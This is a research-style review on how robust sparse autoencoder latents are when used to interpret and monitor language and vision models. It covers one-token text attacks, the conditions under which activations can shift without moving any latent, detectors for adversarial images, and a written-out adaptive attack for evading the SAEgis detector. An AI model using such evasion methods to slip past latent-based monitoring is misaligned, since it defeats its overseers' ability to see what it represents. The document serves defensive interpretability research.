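### Was the model really unaffected?

Li and colleagues write that their attacks work "without notably affecting the base LLM's activations", and later work such as *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) cites them for the finding that the activations don't materially change. This can't be literally true, since the latents can't change unless the activations do. A more defensible claim is that the activations change in ways that hardly affect the model's output.

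Li and colleagues' search does not require the model's output to stay the same, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues' attack on saliency maps penalized changes to the classifier's output. Li and colleagues only limit the number of tokens and check the model afterwards in two ways.

The first check is their linear probe for one broad concept, such as harmfulness. After the attacks, the probe's miss rate rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. This is evidence that the broad concept remains in the activation while many latents change. Someone who reads only the latents could be misled if the probe still classifies a request as harmful but its latents look more like those of a benign prompt.

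But a probe measures a single direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the activation could move far in other directions without changing the probe's output. The comparison is also uneven because the probe makes one coarse distinction between two very different groups of texts, while the overlap ratio is sensitive to every latent near the cutoff. A fairer test would train a similar classifier on the latents and measure how many more cases it missed after the same attacks.

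The result also doesn't show that probes are robust, because the attacks weren't aimed at the probe. Probes can fail even when nobody is attacking them. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B to detect malicious prompts, then added ordinary typing errors, about three characters per message. With the threshold set to give 1% false alarms, the share of malicious prompts that the probe caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. At 5% false alarms it fell by only 2.8 points, so how robust the probe looks depends on the threshold. A language model that compared the original and misspelled prompts rated the user's intent as the same in about 95% of pairs.

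David and colleagues also found that a typo's effect depends heavily on where the activation is read. A typo rotates the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees, but the effect falls below 15% of that within about ten tokens. When they added a short fixed text after the message and trained the probe to read the activation there, the loss at a 1% false-alarm rate shrank from 12 points to 0.6. The phrase "The previous sentence is about" may have protected Li and colleagues' probe in the same way. If so, it should have given the SAE some protection too, but the attacks on latents still succeeded.

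The second check compares the model's summaries of the text before and after an attack. The added phrase prompts the model to write these summaries, which Li and colleagues read by hand. In the first version of the paper, they had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether the two summaries had the same main topic. It found no significant difference for 93 to 100% of successful attacks, depending on the model, dataset and type of edit, and it agreed with human labels in 98 of 100 cases.

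Having "the same main topic" is a weak test of whether the output stayed the same. In one pair that counted as unchanged, the first output described "the artist" and then a painting of a dream, while the second described "the artist's work" and then the artist's life and year of birth. Some edits clearly failed to preserve even the topic. When the search added "differential geometryDegrees" to a sentence about a statue of a civil rights activist, Gemma 2 9B stopped summarizing the statue and wrote about the geometry of curves and surfaces, so the latents for that text should have changed.

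The summaries are still better evidence than the probe that the model's output stays roughly the same, because they are output. They show that the model can usually ignore a strange token when it states the topic, but it may still represent that token, and an SAE is supposed to display what the model represents, including what it leaves out of its output. New latents after a nonsense edit may therefore be accurate. The loss of old latents is harder to explain this way, especially when the word that normally activates the latent is still there, as with "hurled". A stricter test would limit the attacker to edits that people judge to preserve the meaning, and would compare the model's next-token probabilities as well as its summaries.

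### Fluent edits and newer models

An attacker trying to get past a filter also has to avoid looking suspicious, and a request with "HttpClientModule" in the middle is easy to notice. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, study a related search that tries to keep the text natural. They collected 205 latents from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama, and looked for text that activates each one as strongly as possible. They started with a variant of GCG that penalizes tokens to which the model assigns low probability. They improved it by periodically having a language model rewrite the candidates, or by freezing the tokens that contribute most to the latent and having a second model fill in the rest.

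These changes gave a better balance between activation and fluency, although Graham and colleagues say that existing methods still aren't fluent enough for practical safety uses. They also had a different aim, which was to learn which texts activate a latent, and they didn't require the latent's concept to be absent from those texts. A fluent text about dogs that activates a "dog" latent would meet their aim, but it wouldn't mislead anyone who relies on the label.

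They also found that such searches can exploit double meanings. In a story where economists assess a healthcare plan, a search meant to make the model end with "rash" instead of "sound" inserted words about shingles, fever and headache, which fit the medical sense of "rash". The word "defenses" in the edited business headline may work similarly.

No one seems to have published a replication of the one-token attacks on newer models and dictionaries. The closest evidence comes from paraphrases that weren't designed as attacks. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used Gemma 3 27B with the newer Gemma Scope 2 SAEs and compared the latents active on 300 English sentences with those active on their paraphrases. On average, 63% of the latents active on either version were active on both (a Jaccard overlap of 0.63).

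Jaccard values are lower than concept overlap ratios for the same data. If two texts each have k active latents and share a fraction r of them, the Jaccard overlap is r / (2 − r), so 0.63 corresponds to an r of about 0.77. This is slightly above the 66 to 73% that Li and colleagues found for synonyms, even though a paraphrase changes more of the sentence. But Karne chose SAEs with only 10 to 20 active latents per token, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. They suggest that newer dictionaries are still sensitive to wording, but they don't show how much a deliberate search could change which latents are active.

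## Can a model's behavior change while its latents stay the same?

A model's behavior can in principle change while its latents stay the same, because an SAE leaves out part of every activation and the model's later layers still receive that part. Li and colleagues' one-token attacks did the opposite, changing the latents while leaving the model's summaries roughly the same. A change in behavior without a change in latents would be worse for anyone who uses latents to monitor a model, because they would get no warning. Linear algebra shows that a layer's activations can change in many ways without affecting the latents, but there is much less evidence about whether an attacker could cause such changes through the input.

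### Moving an activation without moving its latents

Take an activation h on which a set A of latents is active, and write W_A for the rows of the encoder matrix that belong to those latents. Adding a shift δ to the activation changes their pre-activations by W_A δ. They therefore keep their exact strengths if

W_A δ = 0

The pre-activations of the inactive latents may change, provided that each one stays below its threshold:

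w_j · (h + δ) + b_j < θ_j for every latent j outside A

(Under TopK, the threshold is the smallest active value, which stays put because no active latent moves.) If both conditions hold, the latents are the same as before, and so is the reconstruction ĥ. The whole shift goes into the reconstruction error:

(h + δ) − ĥ = (h − ĥ) + δ

For example, suppose a two-dimensional layer has two latents, each of which reads one coordinate and activates only when that coordinate exceeds 1. At h = (3, 0), only the first latent is active, and the reconstruction is perfect. Moving to (3, 0.9) changes neither latent, but a unit in the next layer that responds when the second coordinate exceeds 0.5 would switch on. At (3, 1.1), the second latent would also activate, so the shift would be visible in the latents.

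Wider layers leave far more room for shifts that don't change the active latents. In a layer with 3,584 dimensions and 100 active latents, for example, the equation W_A δ = 0 puts 100 constraints on 3,584 numbers, so its solutions fill a space of at least 3,484 dimensions. Small shifts in this space would have no effect on an output only if the output's gradient lay entirely within the span of the 100 active encoder directions, and SAE training does not optimize for that.

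The thresholds limit how far the activation can move before an inactive latent switches on. Suppose the dictionary has 131,000 latents with random encoder directions of length one, and every inactive latent is at least 0.5 below its threshold. A random shift of length one then moves a typical inactive latent by less than 0.02 and raises the most affected one by about 0.07, so the shift can reach a length of about 7 before any of them switches on. Real encoder directions aren't random, and many inactive latents are probably closer to their thresholds, so the distance could be much smaller.

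A monitor that ignores how strongly latents are active, or tracks only a dozen chosen ones, leaves still more room.

### What an input can reach

All of this assumes someone who can set the activation directly, whereas a user can only type a prompt. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove a related limit for activation steering, the practice of adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. Only finitely many prompts exist up to a given length, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. A steered activation almost surely falls between these points. The proof covers random vectors and the kind researchers usually use, the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. Even a vector built to match another prompt's activation at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

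Mishra and colleagues also looked for prompts that would reproduce steered activations in three open-weight models. The candidate prompts reproduced neither the activations nor the responses.

By similar reasoning, probably no text edit leaves every active latent at exactly the same strength on the tokens after it. But an attacker doesn't need an exact match, because no practical monitor would react to a change in the sixth decimal place, and the theorem doesn't rule out prompts that come close. The 3,484 dimensions are still a poor guide to what a user could do by typing. They matter more for someone who can edit activations or retrain the model, such as a company preparing for an audit.

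In December 2024, Bailey and colleagues showed that attackers can evade latent-based detectors, though in at least one domain evading them made the model worse at its task.

### How much do the latents leave out?

An SAE can leave out much more of an activation than its reported reconstruction error suggests. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to a few entries of the activation that take enormous values on certain tokens. Because of them, up to 99.9% of the variance can lie along a single direction, which an SAE reconstructs almost perfectly. If w₁ is that direction's share of the variance, then

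unexplained share outside that direction ≈ reported unexplained share / (1 − w₁)

For Qwen 2.5 7B, SAEs that explain 99.96% of the total variance leave 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, which is about 890 times the unexplained share of the total. Across the models that Delisle and Tan tested, 12 to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction was unexplained. The gap is smaller for the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, where this share is about twice the unexplained share of the total. An explained-variance score of 99.96% therefore doesn't guarantee that the error is too small to matter.

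Variance also doesn't measure influence on the output. Researchers often call the error "dark matter", but Shi and colleagues point out that the term refers to quantities that can't be compared. These include the share of variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct and the share of traced influence between parts of the model that runs through the errors.

### Does the model use what is in the error?

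Researchers often test a sparse autoencoder by replacing an activation with its reconstruction and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities change. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that this replacement changes the probabilities considerably more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction, which suggests that the reconstruction error isn't just noise.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but questioned the comparison with purely random directions, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. They therefore generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and shifted activations in the direction of the difference between two of these. Such shifts changed the output about as much as the SAE's errors did, although the match varied by layer.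 An earlier attempt at a realistic baseline had shifted the original activation toward another one, which partly subtracts the original and so disrupts the output more.

After the correction, SAE errors no longer seem unusually harmful, but they aren't harmless, since they disrupt the model's output about as much as realistic differences between activations do.

Lee and Heimersheim also found that the output hardly changes while a shift is short, then changes more steadily as the shift gets longer. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes similar plateaus around real activations and reports that artificial activations built from SAE latents lack them. This makes an attack harder, because the shift has to be long enough to leave the plateau but short enough to keep every inactive latent below its threshold. It's unclear how often a shift can do both.

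Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAE reconstruction error by fitting a linear map from the activation to the error vector for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The map predicted about half of the error, with a range of 15 to 72% across SAEs. They then replaced activations in Gemma 2 9B with the reconstruction plus either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the error. Adding each part reduced the damage to the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the model seems to use both.

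The predictable part of the error probably includes features that the dictionary hasn't learned. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part separately, the latents from the predictable part were about 5 percentage points easier to interpret. This gap is small and comes from one original SAE. Larger dictionaries reduce the predictable part, but in the middle layers the unpredictable part stayed about the same size at a fixed level of sparsity. Large SAEs also had trouble with mostly the same tokens as small ones. If these trends continue, a bigger dictionary will reduce the error but not eliminate it.

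An SAE with a larger reconstruction error can preserve more of the model's behavior. Some SAEs are trained on the model's output instead of on the activation, and Lee and Heimersheim note that these generally have large errors with little effect on the output. In *ReSAE* (2026), dictionaries that explained less variance preserved the model's predictions better when they replaced activations at several layers at once. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma 3 1B. On three tasks, reconstruction error had almost no correlation (between −0.11 and 0.03) with two measures of how badly the effects of separate latents predicted their combined effect on behavior.

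### A case where the error affects grammar

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary study of subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B, comes closest to showing directly that a model's behavior can change while its latents stay the same. In a sentence that begins "The girl that the assistants hate", the next verb must agree with "girl", not "assistants". The study replaced the reconstruction errors at the last token with their averages over the dataset, in all but the last two layers. On a scale where 1 is the full model's preference for the correct verb and 0 is the result when averages replace everything, the score fell to 0.13, so the latents alone weren't enough for the model to choose the right verb.

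Restoring a few dozen latents in layers 18 and 19 to their original values brought the score back to between 0.8 and 0.9. The errors in earlier layers apparently help produce latents that become visible in later layers. This helps monitoring, because a change that one SAE misses may show up in a later layer's SAE, and an attacker would have to avoid both.

One commenter on the study suggested that the later layers fail only because removing the errors produces activations unlike any the model normally encounters. But swapping in the errors from a sentence with the other grammatical number pushed the model toward the other verb form, which is hard to explain if the errors contain nothing specific to the sentence.

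The swap changes the error and the behavior while the original latents stay in place, but only because the method treats the latents and the error as separate inputs to the rest of the model. If someone ran the encoder again on the altered activation, W_A δ would not necessarily be zero, and the latents could change. The study also covers one task in one model, and it uses only about a third of the original sentences, those on which the model was confident, because its measure is unstable on the rest.

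### Edits that change the meaning but barely move the latents

There is some evidence from ordinary text as well. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared pairs of sentences that differ in one important detail, such as "There is a small pleural effusion" and "There is no pleural effusion". The measure was the distance between the two sets of latents, divided by the length of the original latent vector:

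D = ‖z′ − z‖ / ‖z‖

In Qwen 2.5 3B, the 20% of pairs that moved least had an average D of 0.03 for negation and 0.003 for left-right swaps.

A small change in the latents can still carry all the relevant information. Changing the number of doses in a sentence also moved the latents very little in some pairs, yet a linear probe could read the dose from them perfectly. Negation is a better candidate for a real blind spot in the SAE. A probe on Qwen's activations separated negated from affirmed sentences with an AUROC of 1.00, while a probe on the latents reached 0.85. (The AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random negated sentence above a random affirmed one.) So the SAE lost part of a distinction present in the activations.

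But a standard SAE separated negation perfectly in a separate experiment on the same model, so the loss may depend on the particular dictionary or sentences. The SAEs were also small, with 4,096 latents each. Balogh didn't test whether the model's output changed while its latents stayed fixed. A model that distinguishes "small" from "no" would presumably answer a question about the patient differently depending on the word, but the latents moved a little even in the weakest pairs.

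### What nobody seems to have measured

There seems to be no published estimate of how often a model's output can change while its latents stay the same. Researchers could search an open-weight model's activations directly for shifts that change the output, and record how much it changes before a latent switches on. That would give a rough upper limit for one layer. A search over actual prompts would probably find much less change. The result would also depend on how much variation in a latent's strength the monitor tolerates, and on how many tokens and layers it checks.

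It's also unclear how well a defender could catch these shifts by monitoring reconstruction error. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that inputs unlike the training data often produce larger errors. But adding a perpendicular shift of length 5 to an error of length 10 increases its length only to √125, or about 11.2. That 12% increase could easily be lost in the normal variation between tokens. In image models, reconstruction error failed to flag ordinary adversarial attacks even though the attacks did show up in the latents. Engels and colleagues also found that they could predict 70 to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length from the activation alone, so a defender might do better by looking for errors larger than the activation predicts. However, the shift would also change the activation used for that prediction.

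## What do adversarial images do to sparse dictionary latents?

Adversarial images that fool a vision model also tend to change its SAE latents, often clearly enough that a program can detect the attack by counting active latents. This is compatible with the one-token text attacks, which showed how easily latents can be manipulated, because the attackers had different goals. Li and colleagues searched for inputs that change the latents, while the image attacks discussed here were designed to change the model's output, with no attempt to control the latents.

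### Does the attack pass through the latents?

The most direct test uses CLIP, a family of models trained on captioned images. CLIP turns both images and phrases into vectors, and classifies an image by finding which of several phrases, such as "a photo of a tabby cat", has the vector most similar to the image's. Its image encoder cuts the image into patches and processes one token per patch, plus a "class token" whose final activation becomes the image's vector.

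Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, mainly argue that interference can make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples. In an appendix, they examine how such examples affect latents, using a 12-layer CLIP model (ViT-B/32), SAEs with 49,152 latents, and 10,000 pairs of an original image and an attacked version that fooled the model. No pixel value changed by more than 0.02, or about 5 steps on the 0 to 255 color scale if the values run from 0 to 1.

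They then replaced the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and let the later layers continue from there. The model's accuracy was as follows:

| Input | No SAE | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked images | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Images with random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

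(The 100% and 0% simply reflect the choice of images.)

Most of the attack seems to survive in the latents. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction, which depends only on the latents, raised accuracy to only 1 or 2% at the three earlier layers and 11% at layer 11. If the attack had worked through the reconstruction error, the replacement would have removed it and the model would mostly have recovered the right label. These images therefore aren't a case where the output changes but the latents stay the same.

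The results at earlier layers are harder to interpret because Stevinson and colleagues don't specify whether the SAE replaced the class token, the patch tokens or both. If it replaced only the class token at layer 2, the patch tokens could still have carried the attack to later layers. This can't happen at layer 11, the last layer, because the output there depends only on the class token, and the drop in clean accuracy to 86% suggests that the SAE did replace that token. The layer 11 result is therefore the most reliable evidence, even though the SAE reduces accuracy on clean images more at that layer.

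Stevinson and colleagues compared the original images with attacked and noisy versions by measuring how many latents were active, how many of them two versions shared (as a count and as a Jaccard overlap), and how strongly they were active. They did so at several layers, for the class token and for the average of the patch tokens, with activation cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.001. Noise is the right baseline because any change to the pixels will probably turn some borderline latents on or off. The experiment doesn't identify which latents changed. It also doesn't support a specific figure for latent turnover, because they present the results only as histograms, without averages or statistical tests, and call the work preliminary and exploratory.

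Borderline latents may matter even more for images than for text, because image SAEs can be much less sparse. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found 300 to 700 active latents per patch in CLIP, compared with 20 to 50 per token in GPT-2.

If an attack makes CLIP classify a dog as a car and activates the latents for cars, someone who used the latents to identify the object in the picture would make the same mistake as CLIP. To detect the attack, they would need to know which latents respond to attacks in general.

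### Counting latents to detect an attack

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a way to find such latents. Its detector, SAEgis, works on Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a vision-language model (a chatbot that accepts images). The attacks alter an image so that the model describes something the picture doesn't show. The SAEs have 32,768 latents, with 64 active on each token, and were trained on 500,000 samples from a general image dataset, with no adversarial training.

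The method has five steps:

1. Run clean and attacked images through the model with the prompt "Describe this image." For each image, multiply a latent's highest activation on any image token by log(1 + the number of image tokens on which it is active).
2. Average these scores over the attacked images, subtract the average over the clean images, and keep the 256 latents with the largest differences.
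3. For a new image, count how many of the 256 are active on each image token and average the counts. Call the result N.
4. Compute N for 100 other clean images and set a threshold that only 2% of them exceed.
5. Flag any image whose N is above the threshold.

The logarithm in step 1 prevents weak but widespread activity from dominating the ranking. For example, a latent that peaks at 4 and is active on three tokens scores 5.5, and one that peaks at 2 and is active on 200 tokens scores 10.6. Without the logarithm, they would score 12 and 400.

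The detector needs attacked images only for choosing its latents. The main experiments used 100 attacked images, but in one test 10 were enough for an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of around 80%. The detector needed at least 128 latents for stable recall, so the signal is spread over many latents and no single one works as a detector.

The study compares SAEgis with a dense baseline that uses the model's activations directly. This baseline averages the activations of clean and attacked images separately, then checks which average a new image's activations resemble more. Both methods can use the projection layer alone, which passes visual information to the language model, or combine it with two layers of the vision encoder.

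The table gives average precision (the share of flagged images that had been attacked) and recall (the share of attacked images the detector caught). The averages for new attacks are calculated from the study's separate results.

| Detector | Same kind of images, same attack | New kind of images | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents, one layer | 98% / 90% | 93% / 85% | 95% / 41% |
| Latents, three layers | 98% / 97% | 93% / 96% | 99% / 96% |
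| Dense, one layer | 98% / 88% | 68% / 93% | 96% / 43% |
| Dense, three layers | 98% / 99% | 71% / 100% | 99% / 97% |

With three layers, the latents have a real advantage only when the kind of image changes, for example from medical images to ordinary photographs. In that case, the dense detector still catches almost every attack but also flags many clean images. When the kind of image stays the same, the dense detector does about as well as the latents or slightly better, even if the attack is new. The dense detector is a very simple baseline, so a classifier trained on the dense activations of several kinds of images might match the latents.

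At the 2% false-alarm target, the detectors failed badly in some tests, which the averages don't show. In one test, detectors trained on medical images were used to find a recent attack, FOA-Attack, in ordinary photographs. The precision and recall for that test imply that three-layer SAEgis flagged about 22 of the 100 clean images, and the dense version about 78. Even the SAEgis rate was about 11 times the target, possibly because a threshold set on one kind of image doesn't suit another.

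The precision figures also depend on half of all images being attacked, as in the test sets. If only one image in 1,000 were attacked, a detector with 97% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate would be wrong about more than 95% of the images it flagged.

### Which latents respond to an unfamiliar attack?

Single-layer results are much worse for new attacks. SAEgis selected its latents using an older attack, SSA-CWA, and was then tested on M-Attack and FOA-Attack. At the projection layer, it detected only 28 to 58% of the attacked images, depending on the dataset. The dense detector at that layer detected 3 or 4% on one dataset. But with latents from the first block of the vision encoder, SAEgis detected 83 to 98%.

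The study suggests that different attacks leave similar traces in textures and edges, which early layers represent, but change the deeper representations in different ways. Consistent with this, the 256 latents selected for each attack overlap a lot in the first block, but in deeper layers those for SSA-CWA overlap less with the others.

If this is right, the detector mostly responds to unusual texture. That is useful in a filter, but it gives little information about what the attack made the model represent.

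The evidence for generalization is weaker than it looks. M-Attack and FOA-Attack have similar designs and lead to almost the same latents being selected, so testing on both is close to testing on one. The study also chose its layers after preliminary experiments with FOA-Attack, so that attack was not a fully unseen test.

The study tested whether reconstruction error could reveal attacks, but the error differed negligibly between clean and attacked images. This agrees with the CLIP result that most of the attack survives in the reconstruction. An attack designed to leave the latents unchanged might affect the error more.

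### Suppressing latents that respond to text

In a typographic attack, someone writes a misleading word on a picture or on a note stuck to an object, and CLIP classifies the word instead of the object. These attacks are easy to see, so they don't fit the usual definition of a small adversarial change, but they are a good test of whether latents can help repair a model.

Joseph and colleagues looked for latents in CLIP's last layer that respond to writing. They added text to ordinary images and selected latents whose average activation rose by more than a set amount. They then added any latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one already selected. They set the resulting 495 latents, out of 49,152, to zero for every image.

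Accuracy rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79% on three benchmarks, but fell by 0.7 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Defense-Prefix, an existing method that adds a learned token to the text prompts, scored 73%, 66% and 83% on the same three benchmarks. Combining the two methods raised accuracy on the third benchmark to 88% and made little difference on the other two.

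The picture contains writing, so a latent for text should be active, and there is no sign here that the attack made the latents activate incorrectly. The model mistakenly gives the writing too much weight when asked about the object, and setting the latents to zero reduces that weight.

The same repair is possible without a dictionary. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) switches off attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The method ranks CLIP's heads by how much attention each gives to the region with text, then switches them off one by one. It keeps only the changes that improve accuracy on attacked images, and stops before accuracy on ordinary images falls by a full percentage point. It switched off at most about a tenth of the heads in every model tested, and improved accuracy on a version of ImageNet-100 with added text by up to 22 points.

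A dictionary may still help to identify which attention heads to modify. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained sparse transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a component's output instead of rebuilding its input. They gave each head its own encoder and looked for heads whose latents respond mainly to text. In those heads, they redirected the class token's attention away from the image patches.

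Averaged over five CLIP models, the better-balanced version of this method raised accuracy on the same three benchmarks from 55.1, 55.1 and 45.6% to 70.8, 71.6 and 75.8%. Dyslexify reached 66.1, 70.9 and 63.7% in Liu and colleagues' comparison, but 68.5, 72.2 and 70.7% in its creators' own tests with more data. Using a dictionary therefore gives only a modest advantage, except on the last benchmark. Liu and colleagues suggest that suppressing SAE latents directly may not be able to raise accuracy as much, but they left the method of Joseph and colleagues out of their comparison, citing the availability of its code.

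The approach of Liu and colleagues also has the advantage that an attacker can't disable the defense just by changing which latents an image activates, because it uses the dictionary before deployment and never uses the latents of new images.

### Patches that disrupt a robot

In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tried to defend robots against adversarial patches, which are small, printed-looking patterns that an attacker places in the camera's view. They worked in simulation with π0.5 and SmolVLA, two models that take images and an instruction and output a robot's movements.

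They trained SAEs on ordinary runs, then switched a patch on and off and looked for the latent whose activation best tracked it. To decide when an attack was under way, they used a linear probe on the dense activations. Whenever the probe detected a patch, they subtracted part of the latent's contribution:

h′ = h − λ · z_j · d_j

Here z_j is the latent's activation, d_j is its decoder direction, and λ sets how much to remove. The main experiments used λ between 0.2 and 0.3.

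The probe detected 82 to 85% of the frames with a patch, with a false alarm rate below 1%. Suppressing the latent worked less well. When the patch appeared ten times during a run, suppression raised π0.5's success rate from 26.0 to 32.4%. In the three other main comparisons, the gain was between 1.0 and 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with 500 runs per condition. When the patch stayed visible throughout, suppression lowered π0.5's success rate from 12.4 to 9.0%.

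The defense did far better against an unoptimized picture of a robot gripper. With ten appearances, π0.5's success rate rose from 4.4% to 33.6%. But the probe in this test was trained on that picture, and Horiba and colleagues leave unseen attacks to future work. A probe trained on the optimized patch flagged only 2 to 6% of frames with a plain black or white patch, though it flagged every frame with a patch of random noise.

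It is unclear what the latent represents. It can't simply represent "adversarial patch", because the SAE never saw one during training. Suppressing it constantly when there was no attack reduced π0.5's success rate from 54.4% to 35.2%, so it apparently carries something the robot needs in ordinary scenes. The patch may therefore activate it spuriously. If so, the latent is useful for detecting the patch because its activation no longer reliably indicates what it normally represents.

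The same may be true of SAEgis. It also learns its latents without attacked images, and they respond to pixel changes that shouldn't alter the picture's meaning. A detector can use that response, but it may mislead a person who trusts the latents' usual labels.

### What happens if the attacker targets the detector?

The success of these detectors shows that ordinary attacks leave traces in the latents. But none of the attacks was designed to remove those traces, so the results don't show how hard that would be for an attacker. The tests of SAEgis include no adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the detector. Horiba and colleagues optimized their patch against the robot's model without the defense, and Joseph and colleagues used existing benchmarks.

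An adaptive attack on SAEgis would be easy to write down. The attacker would look for an altered image x′ that minimizes

attack loss(x′) + λ · max(0, N(x′) − τ)

while keeping every pixel within the usual limit. The first term makes the model describe the wrong thing, and the second penalizes the attacker only if the count N exceeds the detector's threshold τ. Since the count changes in jumps, the search would need a smooth substitute, as it did for text, such as the total strength of the 256 latents. Pixels should make the search easier than tokens do.

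The attack might not succeed. If small pixel changes can fool the model only by creating the textures that the first block's latents detect, removing those traces would also weaken the attack. But the detector uses only 256 of the 32,768 latents at each layer, so there may be many other ways to change the output. The text experiments also give some reason to think the attack could evade the detector. Li and colleagues suggest that interpretable latents are especially easy to switch off because they respond selectively instead of staying constantly high or low, and a detector needs selective latents too.

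An attacker can quite feasibly include the defense in the search. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for language models by inserting an SAE between layers and letting the attacker use gradients that pass through it. But the attacker there still aims to change the model's output and doesn't have to keep any latent activations low.

None of these image studies tried a direct counterpart to the text attacks, which would change an image's latents while keeping CLIP's label the same. Older experiments by Sabour and colleagues suggest that small pixel changes give an attacker a lot of control over an activation. But the label nearly always changed too, so the experiments don't show how far the latents could move without changing the label.

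## Does the fragility come from the encoder or from interference in the model?

An edit can switch a latent because it moves the model's activation a long way, or because the latent is so close to its threshold that a short move is enough. A simple bound helps to tell these apart. If w is the row of the encoder matrix that belongs to a latent, and an edit changes the activation by Δh, then the latent's pre-activation changes by w · Δh, and

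|w · Δh| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖Δh‖

The latent can switch only if this change exceeds its margin, the distance between its pre-activation and its threshold. For example, if the weights have length 1 and the margin is 0.5, the activation has to move by at least 0.5.

The weights and the margin belong to the SAE, so if very short moves are enough, the problem lies in the dictionary. But the language model computes Δh before the SAE does anything, so if a single token produces a huge Δh, the SAE isn't responsible. Large weights aren't harmful by themselves, because doubling a latent's weights, bias and threshold also doubles its margin, and the latent then switches on exactly the same inputs as before. What matters is the margin divided by ‖w‖. (Under TopK, a latent loses its place when a rival overtakes it, so the margin is the difference between the two pre-activations, and ‖w‖ becomes the length of the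 difference between the two rows.)

Some evidence points to both. Huang and colleagues' paraphrases mostly removed latents that had been close to the cutoff, which suggests small margins in the encoder. On the model's side, David and colleagues measured a rotation of about 50 degrees in the activation at a misspelled token, which amounts to a shift about 85% as long as the activation. Li and colleagues' one-token attacks mostly suppressed latents that had been very active, so small margins are probably not the main reason those attacks worked.

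The bound describes a worst case, in which Δh points directly along w. In a layer with 3,584 dimensions, a random shift typically has only about 1/60 of its length along any given direction. So if a moderate shift switches a latent with a wide margin, the shift must be more closely aligned with w than a random one would be. The edit may have changed how strongly the model represents the latent's concept, in which case the latent should switch. Or many unrelated features may have changed slightly, and their small components along w added up. This second case is interference, and it's harder to say whether it is a fault of the encoder or the model.

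### A hundred small nudges

Suppose a layer has a target direction and a hundred other feature directions, all of length 1. Each of the hundred overlaps the target by 0.1 and each of the others by 0.01. An attacker finds an input that raises the strength of each of the hundred features from 0 to 0.05 and leaves the target feature at 0.

An encoder that takes the dot product with each direction computes 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 for the target and 0.05 + 99 × 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.10 for each of the others. With a threshold of 0.3, only the target's latent is active, even though the target is the one feature that is absent.

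A natural response is to blame the encoder, because it reads each direction separately and never asks whether the other features already explain the activation. Sparse coding does take this into account. It searches for the code z that minimizes

½ ‖h − Dz‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

where the columns of D are the dictionary directions and the penalty λ discourages large or numerous strengths. But this doesn't necessarily fix the mistake:

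| Method | Target | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 0 | 0.05 |
| One-pass encoder, before the threshold | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Sparse coding, λ = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Sparse coding, λ = 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Exact recovery without noise | 0 | 0.05 |

With λ = 0.1, sparse coding also returns only the target. The true code reconstructs the activation perfectly, but its strengths add up to 5, so its loss is 0.5. The false code leaves a sizable error, but its total loss is only about 0.17. Sparse coding favors explanations with a few strong features over those with many weak ones, and the attacker has chosen an input for which the correct explanation is many weak features.

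Exact recovery requires Dz to equal h, and it finds the right answer here because only one combination of these 101 directions produces this activation. A real dictionary has far more directions than the layer has dimensions, so many combinations produce the same activation. Choosing the one with the smallest total strength is guaranteed to be correct only if the true code is sparse enough, and a code with a hundred weak features may not be. Real activations also contain a remainder that no feature accounts for.

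Exact recovery cancels the interference and so is immune to this particular attack, but it is more sensitive to some others. To read the target as 0 in this example, it in effect takes the dot product of h with a vector that is perpendicular to all hundred other directions. This vector has a length of about 1.42, while the encoder's has a length of 1. By the bound above, a well-aimed shift can therefore move the exact reading about 42% further than a shift of the same size can move the encoder's.

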